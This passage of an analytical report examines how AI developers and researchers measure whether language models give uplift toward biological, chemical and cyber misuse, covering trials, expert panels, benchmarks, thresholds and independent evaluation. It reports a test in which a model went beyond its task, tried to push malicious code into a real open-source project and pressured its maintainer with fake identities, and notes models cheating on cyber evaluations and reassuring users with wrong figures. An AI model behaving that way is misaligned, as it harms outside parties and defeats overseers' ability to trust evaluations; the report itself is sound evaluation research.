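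The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The tasks were too hard for a trial of this size. Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that an easy task hides uplift, but a task that hardly anyone finishes even with a model's help hides it too.

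Even 320 people per group would be far too few to determine whether novices are dangerous. In the earlier comparison of novices with experts, raising novices' chance of a successful attack by 0.07 of a percentage point was enough to outweigh any possible gain among experts. The interval here extends to about a hundred times that. The two figures measure different things, since finishing these tasks is much easier than carrying out an attack, but no affordable trial could detect a gain of 0.07 of a point in either success rate.

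### Why novices did so much better on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' result. They gave biology novices eight sets of problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"). Some were multiple-choice questions about virology or molecular biology, and others were long coding problems. Novices had up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

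The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and when performance improves, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the accuracies. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with models gave correct answers roughly three and a half times as often.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the question sets, and novices with models also beat the experts on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts averaged 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with models, and experts 31%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison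 doesn't show how a novice with a model would do against an expert with one.

The design was looser than that of the laboratory trial. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls both studies randomised controlled trials, but that is only partly true of this one. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 people who did the coding problems. Ten others did the other six sets over two months, switching between working with and without models in a fixed pattern. This has the advantage of comparing each person with themselves, but the results for those sets come from only ten people. A few participants also found questions from two of the public sets posted online. Even so, an improvement from 5% to 17% is too large for these faults to explain easily, and people with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology problem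 for which Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add.

The two studies probably got different results because they gave people different tasks. The quality of the models can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A model that knows the answer to a virology question can supply it, but in the laboratory the person still has to keep the cells alive, notice that something looks wrong and repeat the step correctly. A model can improve someone's knowledge a great deal without changing the outcome much if lack of knowledge wasn't their main obstacle.

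Success at a long job also depends on getting through every stage. In an invented example, half of all novices get through the planning, and one in ten of those can then do the practical work, so 5% finish. If a model raises success at planning from 50% to 70% but doesn't make the practical work easier, only 7% finish. With 75 people in each group, a trial of planning would probably detect the improvement, but a trial of the whole job would almost certainly miss it.

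The participants also differed. Those in the computer study were new to biology, but some had experience in testing AI models or writing prompts. The laboratory participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better at growing cells, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, though better use might have.

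In the computer study, people using models often did worse than the models alone. Zhang and colleagues could compare the two because they included the third arm that Vaccaro and colleagues want in every trial, in which the models work by themselves. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. Many novices checked the models' answers, and those who deferred to them more tended to do better. In the laboratory, deferring would have hurt anyone whose model had supplied the wrong DNA sequence. Novices usually can't tell whether deferring will help them, though experts often can.

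### Testing whether uplift exceeds a threshold

Most of these trials test whether the model made any difference, but a developer deciding on a release needs to know whether the difference was large enough to matter. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposed that developers write down who counts as a non-expert, which kinds of attack the test covers and how much improvement counts as material before collecting any data. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

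Gupta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the help a model gives someone writing a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift is the help it gives someone improving a plan they already have. The two might differ, because a model could be good at producing a first draft but poor at finding the faults in someone else's.

The trial divided about 530 people into three groups. The first group wrote a plan with the internet on the first day and revised it with a model the next day. The second group only wrote a plan with the internet. The third used the model from the start. Comparing first-day plans written with and without the model gives generative uplift, and comparing the first group's two versions gives revisionist uplift. Most participants had taken at least one college course in the relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. Four to six experts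 graded each plan without knowing whether the writer had used a model.

The model's help counted as material only if the improvement on at least one measure of plan quality was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the measure's range, or 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Both conditions had to hold for both generative and revisionist uplift.

Only the radiological plans met this standard, and Amazon changed the model before release. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans, such as avoiding detection, but didn't improve the science. Experts still rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in every domain, from 19% of the biological plans to 69% of the chemical ones. As with the benchmarks, good answers from a model didn't reliably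 lead to better work by the people using it. In at least one domain, the two kinds of uplift went significantly in opposite directions, so measuring only one would have been misleading.

Setting the standard beforehand would address Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's verdicts, but the measure of revisionist uplift is flawed because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. People often improve a plan when they return to it after a night's sleep, and the measure includes that improvement in the model's effect.

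The rule is also strict in the way OpenAI had warned about. An effect has to pass several tests to count, so false alarms will be rare, but the trial will miss some real effects. Failing to show that a model exceeds the threshold also doesn't by itself show that the model is below it. Suppose a trial measures an improvement of 6 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 13. The rule wouldn't count this as material uplift, yet the true effect could well be above 10. To show that a model is below the threshold, a developer would need the whole interval to lie below it.

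If the threshold were a gain of 10 percentage points in completing the laboratory trial's three core tasks, the interval's upper end of 6.9 would show that mid-2025 models fell below it. If the threshold were 5 points, the same data would not show whether the models reached it. METR gives 15 points as an example of the larger effect a future trial might find, but neither METR nor Hong and colleagues say what gain would be dangerous.

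### How few trials have included experts

Almost everyone in the recent public trials was a novice or a student. The 50 biologists in OpenAI's trial are still the largest group of experts in a published trial, but they are hard to compare with the students because they used a less restricted version of GPT-4.

Anthropic has since run smaller trials with experts, all on paper. In 2025, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. Anthropic ran another virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 out of 1 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent (carrying out a series of steps by itself). People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors per plan, down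 from 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6, but a single critical error may be enough to make a plan fail.

These trials matter more now that Anthropic's strongest models have reached its lower threshold, because the company's main open question in biology is now how much the models help experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to run more evaluations with human participants and to work with outside groups to develop new tests for the higher threshold.

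No public trial appears to have compared experts with and without a model in a laboratory, and no large laboratory trial has concentrated on the science and engineering graduates who account for most of the added risk in Righetti's estimates. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the 153-person trial, mentions PhD students as a possible next group.

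According to METR, trials with experts are harder because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and work with dual-use potential needs closer oversight. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR gives for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. People who could run the trial were scarcer than money, and four of them spent more than a year on little else.

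Trials are slow compared with the pace of model development. Four new leading models came out during the 153-person trial, and the ones it tested are now well behind the best. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model can be trusted. METR adds that this only makes sense if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

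## How developers use specialists to test a model before release

Large trials take too long to run before each release, so developers get most of their evidence about expert misuse by having specialists work with the unreleased model and judge its output, and by giving the model tests that specialists have already taken. They publish the results in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes each stage of testing in some detail. Anthropic was already treating its strongest models as having reached CB-1, the lower biology threshold, and tested whether this one had reached CB-2 and could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

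### What the experts scored

Anthropic recruited a panel of specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. Most of them used an early helpful-only version of the model, with web search and research tools. Each worked through a catastrophic scenario with the model, then scored its uplift on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4 and the scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3. A feasibility score of 0 meant the plan had fundamental errors, and a 3 meant a motivated expert could carry it out without major changes.

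The biologists' median uplift score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, rated the new one the same or lower. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The experts considered the scenarios largely feasible.

The feasibility scores are limited evidence of what the model can do, because an expert guided each scenario and could have supplied whatever the model lacked. The uplift scores bear more directly on CB-2, since a 4 means the model gave insights that few experts could supply, which is close to what the threshold describes. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. Still, the chemists' scores of 3, 3 and 0 show how much the result depends on who sits on the panel, and their average is 2, a score none of them gave.

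Anthropic also asked some of its own scientists, its STEM Fellows, to try a similar exercise for the first time. The model did a substantial part of the design work, but reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own knowledge of the subject to phrase questions that got useful answers.

The reviewers' comments are more informative than the scores. Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and reassure users about practical obstacles, then readily revise the plans once someone objected. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch these errors, while others tended to carry them forward. Specialists are the most likely to object, so a team without one is more likely to miss such errors.

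### Biologists paired with AI experts

People who already have the expertise can't easily show whether a model would replace it. To test this, Anthropic worked with an outside firm, Frontier Design Group, on an exercise that paired five biologists with doctorates with people skilled in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans.

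The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Frontier Design and Anthropic concluded that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although specialists still noticed small technical points that the model missed.

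This conclusion goes further than the design allows. Only two of the five teams were specialists, so they would come first and second, the clearest possible result, one time in ten by luck. Every team also had the model, so the small gap between the groups may mean that the model closed a large one, or that general microbiologists can plan this sort of defence nearly as well as specialists without it. Only a comparison with teams that didn't have the model could have separated these explanations.

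Anthropic ran a larger version for Mythos 5.2 in November, with 16 participants on each of two scenarios. One concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth metals. According to passages from the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5, a model from September.

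If the graders are right, the model let people do about three weeks of work in two days. But the graders were estimating how long the work would have taken without the model, and they never saw anyone try it that way. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated one. CB-2 is about whether a model can replace experts, and a model can speed them up a great deal without being able to do that.

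### Tests with human scores to beat

Automated tests are much easier to repeat. For CB-1, Anthropic used the two long virology tasks on which Mythos 5.1 exceeded the company's mark of 0.80. It had developed them with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific consultancy. It also ran a SecureBio test of whether a model could evade DNA manufacturers' checks on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, well short of even the "low concern" mark. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't.

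For CB-2, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that had given a design problem to 57 people since 2018. These people came from the top of the US job market for biologists who use machine learning. They received measurements for a set of RNA sequences, without being told what the measurements meant, and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. People had two to three hours, and each model made eight attempts with two hours of computing time. Anthropic set its first threshold at the 75th percentile of the human scores. Mythos 5.1 beat that threshold in both design and prediction, and also beat the 90th percentile in prediction.

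In the second Dyno test, models predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus, widely used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 scored higher than an existing specialised AI system, but there were no human scores for comparison. Dyno had not published the sequences used in either test, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

Mythos 5.1 passed the first mark on both automated tests for CB-2, but Anthropic still judged that it fell short of the threshold. The company describes these tests as necessary but not sufficient. Designing a good sequence is one early step in a long programme, and the tests don't cover choosing the problem or noticing when a project is going wrong. A high score alone therefore couldn't have shown that the model had reached the threshold, and Anthropic's decision rested on the experts' opinions.

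### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test allows a longer comparison because several companies use it. *Biological weapons development*, a page on TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, chose the test for that reason. SecureBio and its partners built it with contributions from dozens of virologists with doctorates. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio and its partners wanted the questions to test knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find online. Other experts reviewed the questions.

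To get a question right, a person or model has to pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. The experts' average of 22.1% is low but well above that. They could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities.

The test's makers reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts. Progress since then has been slower.

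| | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average) | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 55%, or 59% on the older version |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 59%, or 56% on the older version |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% |

The 2026 scores come from Anthropic, which had updated how it ran the test to suit newer models. The update reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so differences of a few points between recent models mean very little.

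Anthropic considers a score notable if it matches the experts' average. Leading models have scored far above that since o3, so the threshold no longer distinguishes new models from one another. Passing it still helps rule out the reassuring possibility that the models lack the knowledge. But the experts' score is the average for individuals working alone, and a well-resourced team could consult the best virologist it could find. A model's score also overstates what its user is likely to achieve, as the computer study with novices showed.

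### From evidence to a decision

Anthropic based its CB-2 verdict on weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced original ideas and tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it. It built on a user's framing of a problem instead of challenging it, sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and proposed laboratory plans that ignored limits on space or staff. Better prompting reduced these faults somewhat, but the model still lacked ideas and knowledge.

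The experts mostly used the helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that it had somewhat worse faults than the finished model. Removing the refusals may have made the model worse at science, in which case the panel underrated the finished model. Anthropic says it saw similar faults in the final version, but that the possible difference modestly lowers its confidence.

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can require evidence that it has or evidence that it hasn't. Both approaches lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is unclear, a developer that waits for proof of danger releases the model with ordinary safeguards, while one that wants proof of safety adds stronger ones.

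Anthropic took the second approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At the time, its policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and required level 3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Specialists had probed the model, and Anthropic had also run the virology tests and the uplift trial in which people with Opus 4 wrote better plans. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the level 3 threshold, but after these tests it concluded that it could not rule this out for Opus 4. It released the model with level 3 safeguards without having determined that they were required. These included classifiers aimed at weapons requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

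Anthropic did not find that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, though people sometimes cite this decision as proof that it could. The decision made sense because leaving out needed safeguards might contribute to a catastrophe, which is far worse than inconveniencing some users with unneeded ones. The drawback is that a developer can fail to rule out a risk because its tests are poor, even if the model isn't dangerous.

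Other developers made similar decisions that summer. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Google sets alert levels below its thresholds so that it can examine a model more closely before the model becomes dangerous. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for help with such weapons.

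Anthropic has since moved away from strict verdicts of this kind. According to *Section 2*, its February 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic still gave a verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5 in June but described it as much less clear than for earlier models. It now seems to treat its two thresholds differently. When it is unsure whether a model has reached CB-1, it treats the model as if it has. It doesn't do this for CB-2, although it extended its biology safeguards anyway. That may be reasonable if the extra safeguards would stop an expert team, but the difference deserves a fuller explanation.

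Mowshowitz calls these assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks they are usually right. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Gradual change can be missed too, because several modest gains can add up to a large one, and a company that mainly compares each model with the last may never see a large enough difference to change its verdict. Anthropic found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, and three weeks later found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 was a modest improvement as well.

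### What other companies' cards show

OpenAI used specialists differently for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology. It worked with industry experts to design and run tests in medicinal chemistry, quantitative biology, laboratory protocols and applied research, and found the model more useful for beneficial work than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Separate tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put the model at High in biology and chemistry but below Critical. The usefulness results are relevant to this risk rating because a model that is better at helping with laboratory protocols is also better at helping misusers with them. The gap between High and Critical is also so wide that a model could improve a great deal and still be rated High.

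The companies differ less in their use of models without safeguards. OpenAI's cards for its 2025 models also include results from helpful-only versions. The scores are harder to compare. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, lists a score of 76.3% for that model on a cybersecurity test and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a note, the two scores came from different tasks.

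Researchers have proposed STREAM, a common checklist for reporting biology and chemistry tests, so that outsiders can tell what a developer did. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports against it, on the view that fuller disclosure would let many more experts find weaknesses in the tests. The Norwegian research institute Simula took a similar approach in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula aimed to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not to test the models. Such reviews can expose a missing control group, but they can't show whether the published numbers are correct.

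### Cybersecurity

Outsiders play a larger part in cybersecurity testing, perhaps because a computer can often check whether an attack worked. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on two sets of tasks, one it had developed with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and one from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and several partners. With its safeguards off, the model outperformed Mythos 5 on both. Anthropic concluded that the model was still in the lower of its two risk tiers for cyberattacks, because large operations would depend on human input and the model hadn't shown new kinds of offensive ability. It also said the model was getting closer to the upper tier.

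In the separate stress tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic's staff, outside partners and an AI model played the attacker. The company concluded that defeating the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. When classifiers flag a request, it normally goes to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The classifiers flagged Anthropic's cyber capability tests so consistently that the company considers Fable 5.1 no more useful than Opus 4.8 for such work, though that holds only if users can't get past them.

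Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, compared how often different models answered 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a violation rate of 44% for the leading open-weight model, one that anyone can download, compared with below 16% for every leading closed model and below 1% for the best two. Oathout and colleagues score the request separately from the reply, so that a harmless answer to an alarming question doesn't count as a serious finding. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Because the test uses a fixed list of requests, it doesn't show how a model would respond to a persistent attacker, who would do more than ask once.

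Testing a model without safeguards can cause harm. In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and, as it usually did then, left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

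### Who checks the developer

A developer chooses the tests, hires many of the experts, sets the threshold and interprets the results, and it also earns money from the release. It can change the threshold too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. There may have been good reasons for the update, but it is awkward for a developer to set the threshold its own model is judged against.

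Developers can point out that they already use outside testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators that tested the model before release. An Anthropic system card from early 2026 lists biology red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI's findings also seem to have influenced Anthropic's risk assessment. Soon after AISI published them, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

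How independent specialist testing is depends on its terms, which vary. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and had access for ten business days. It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This gave METR a fair amount of independence, since it could have withheld its approval. But METR examined only whether the model would speed up AI research and didn't try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any of its thresholds.

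In biology, outsiders have had a narrower role. The Mythos 5.1 card describes outside experts who scored scenarios and graded plans, but it contains no verdict on CB-2 from an independent organisation. More experts would make the ratings less erratic, but Anthropic would still interpret them. An independent evaluator would need to see the unpublished evidence, question the staff and publish its own conclusion. Some of that evidence is too dangerous to publish, so the public can't check it, which strengthens the case for showing it to a trusted outsider.

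Two recent sets of rules address outside evaluation of AI models, and Anthropic now has a compliance framework that covers both. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require them to use any. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases in which the company can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people have both the expertise and the security arrangements to do the work. Even when an evaluator takes part, the code lets the company decide whether to release the model.

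## How closely a test resembles a capable and determined adversary

An outside evaluator can check whether a company ran its tests properly and read the results fairly, but even a well-run test may not closely resemble a real attack. A faithful test would need a team as large, as expert and as intent on harm as the real attackers, with the same money, equipment and AI tools. The team would have to attempt the actual task, for as many months as it needed. Nobody can run that test, because a team that succeeded would have made a weapon.

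Real tests fall short of this in several ways, some of which make a model look more dangerous than it is and others less dangerous. The direction of the error can also depend on what the testers measure. If participants give up more easily than an attacker would, their success rate comes out too low. But to measure uplift, testers compare people who have a model with people who don't, and those without one may give up sooner, which would make the model's contribution look too large.

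### Motive

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or specialists, whose motives and constraints are different. Zhang and colleagues, for example, paid an hourly rate to most of the people who answered their written questions, with no reward for right answers. Someone who had been planning an attack for years would probably try harder, so tests on people without that motive tend to understate what a real misuser could achieve.

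Testers could pay participants for success, but Paskov and colleagues point out that this would also give the internet group a reason to cheat by using AI. Zhang and colleagues relied on flat pay to keep that group from cheating.

Play-acting also removes some of an attacker's problems, which makes tests overstate the danger. A participant can order supplies and leave notes on the bench without worrying about arrest. The novices in the 153-person laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a lone attacker would have to assemble one without attracting attention. (A state programme wouldn't have this problem, so the bias is mostly in tests meant to represent individuals and small groups.)

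### Time, money and teammates

Most test participants get hours or days to work, and even the laboratory trial lasted only eight weeks. A group with a year could recover from many more mistakes, so short tests understate what such a group could finish.

It is less clear whether they also understate uplift. In the laboratory trial, people with models grew cells about six days sooner than the internet group, so a shorter trial might have found a larger gap. On Zhang and colleagues' problems, more time seems to have favoured the people with models, whose scores improved on most of the question sets as they kept working, while the internet group's scores hardly changed. The two results may differ because extra weeks let a person repeat a failed practical step, but extra hours of searching don't help much if the answer isn't online.

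Limits on computing power have a similar effect when an AI agent does the task alone. AISI found that raising the usual caps changed how capable agents appeared and how difficult a task they could solve. A test with a low cap therefore understates what a misuser with a large budget could get from the same model. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a test overstate a model's capability, because the model may score a success without having the skill the task was meant to measure.

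Many trials also test people one at a time. Suppose a job has three stages, and each of three people can do a different one. Each would fail if tested alone, but together they could finish the job. Individual tests therefore understate what a team could do. But they may overstate how much a model would add, because a complete team already has most of the knowledge that a lone participant gets from the model. A team that lacks one specialist could still gain a lot from a model, but few tests imitate that situation.

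### Harmless tasks

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons, and many countries make it a crime. Testers therefore use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require similar skills. A proxy usually leaves out some of the hardest parts of an attack, such as handling a dangerous organism without becoming infected, so success on it overstates the danger.

Failure on a proxy can understate the danger, because a trial covers only one or a few of the routes an attacker might take. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. If a model helped greatly on one of five routes and not at all on the rest, testers who picked one at random would miss the danger four times out of five, while an attacker could try several and keep the one that worked.

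Proxies can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use in realistic situations. That conclusion seems too strong, because the figure comes from what participants wrote about their work. Someone who never mentions a refusal may never have asked for anything that would trigger one, since a multiple-choice question about virology looks much more innocent than a request for help with a weapon.

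Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to find out which proxies can be trusted. Researchers would rate every task on features such as complexity, required expertise and potential scale of harm, then calculate a similarity $s$ between the proxy and the real task. The chance that uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the real task would be

$$P(\text{valid} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s)}},$$

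where $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ come from pairs of tasks on which researchers have measured both. In a worked example with invented values ($s = 0.78$, $\beta_0 = 0.75$, $\beta_1 = 1.59$), the chance is 88%. With the same $\beta$ values, however, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid, so the example shows only how the calculation works. "Valid" is also a low bar here. It means a correlation of at least 0.25, at which the proxy explains about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task.

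Getting the data is the harder problem. To estimate the two $\beta$ values for weapons, someone would have to measure uplift on real weapons tasks, which proxies are meant to avoid. Researchers can test the method on pairs of harmless tasks, but they would have to assume that the same relationship holds for dangerous ones.

### The price of realism in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity testers can get closer to the real task because a simulated network can work much like a real one. One tester told Paskov and colleagues that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift". But a realistic test can also put third parties at risk.

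AISI chose an open set-up for its July 2026 test of Mythos 5 to match what a capable human attacker could do. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI is now building finer controls over what a model can reach online. This is clearly right, but it will make tests somewhat less realistic, because an attacker wouldn't accept the same limits. Simulations can also give a model real internet access by accident. Anthropic described four other incidents in which Claude was told during a test that it had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected it.

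### Plans without practical work

The contrast between the computer study and the laboratory trial suggests that written plans overstate the danger, perhaps by a lot, because they leave out the practical work.

A confident mistake also matters less in a written test, where it loses some marks. In a laboratory it may waste weeks of work, and the person may never find out which step went wrong. When Zhang and colleagues' participants with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet group.

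Some people think the gap between planning and doing is smaller than it looks. Seth Donoughe argues in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that tacit knowledge matters less than many scientists believe. He wrote the essay in 2026 as he left his post as head of SecureBio's AI group, which found that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. If he is right, a model could teach more of the practical work than the sceptics expect.

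Machines may also do some of that work. In a note accompanying Donoughe's essay, his colleague Ben Mueller reports that a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following a protocol that an AI wrote. This single result doesn't show that robots can replace trained people in general, and an attacker would still need access to the robot. But it means that novices' lack of laboratory skill is a less permanent protection than the laboratory trial might suggest.

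### People who use the model badly

Participants often get less out of a model than it could give them, so tests understate what a more skilled user could do. Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio for comparing people and models shows how much less:

$$S = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\max(\text{H}, \text{AI})}$$

As in the uplift ratio, HAI and H are people's scores with and without the model. AI is the model's score alone. A ratio above 1 means people and the model do better together than either alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the ratio was about 0.5 in molecular biology and 0.7 on LAB-Bench.

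The ratio was above 1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Novices with models scored 28%, and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. But this was one of the two sets whose questions a few participants found online, so the result isn't strong evidence. If the effect is real, the score a model gets on its own isn't an upper limit on what a good user could do with it.

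A capable misuser might use a model much more skillfully than the average test participant, and ordinary users improve with practice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for someone who had never used such a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. So a model can become more dangerous after release without changing. Another interviewee complained that studies often confuse how well people use a model today with how well they will use it in a few years. A release decision depends on both, particularly for a model that anyone can download and keep.

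Training participants before a trial would help it represent capable adversaries, and so would recruiting people who are already good at using AI. Neither would show how much better users will become. Testing the model alone is cheaper, but it only works for tasks that don't involve physical work.

### When a model outgrows its testers

Donoughe also describes a limit on what tests written by experts can measure. Specialists write the questions, and other specialists check the answers. Once a model outperforms the best of them, they can no longer supply the correct answers, and the scores stop distinguishing a very good model from a better one.

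A model reaches this ceiling when no specialist can write a question that it fails or judge an answer that goes beyond what specialists know. A model that beats the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test hasn't necessarily reached it, because the people who wrote the questions still knew the answers.

Suppose a model proposes an experiment that goes against standard practice. This is probably a mistake if the model is weaker than the grader, but if the model is stronger, it may be an improvement, and the grader can't tell whether it is. A cautious grader will understate the model's ability by marking some good ideas as errors, while an impressed one will overstate it by accepting nonsense. Expert panels have the same problem as written tests, so adding more experts of the same standard won't solve it.

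One remedy is to write harder questions. Experts score under 15% on the problems in SecureBio's World Class Biology benchmark, often because the solution depends on something unpublished or hard to find. Harder questions give testers more time, but somebody still has to know the answers.

Donoughe's main proposal is to test models on tasks that people can't do but can check. For example, a model could predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and scientists could then run it. He says SecureBio's early work on this is promising, but that the method doesn't work for new ideas, judgement, research directions or theories, whose value may not become clear for years.

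Anthropic also found originality and judgement lacking in Mythos 5.1 when it decided that the model fell short of the company's upper biology threshold. A model could become excellent at predicting experiments without improving at either, and prediction tests could miss an improvement in both. Some of the experiments that would reveal the most about weapons are also ones that nobody should run.

### Trials that take longer than the models last

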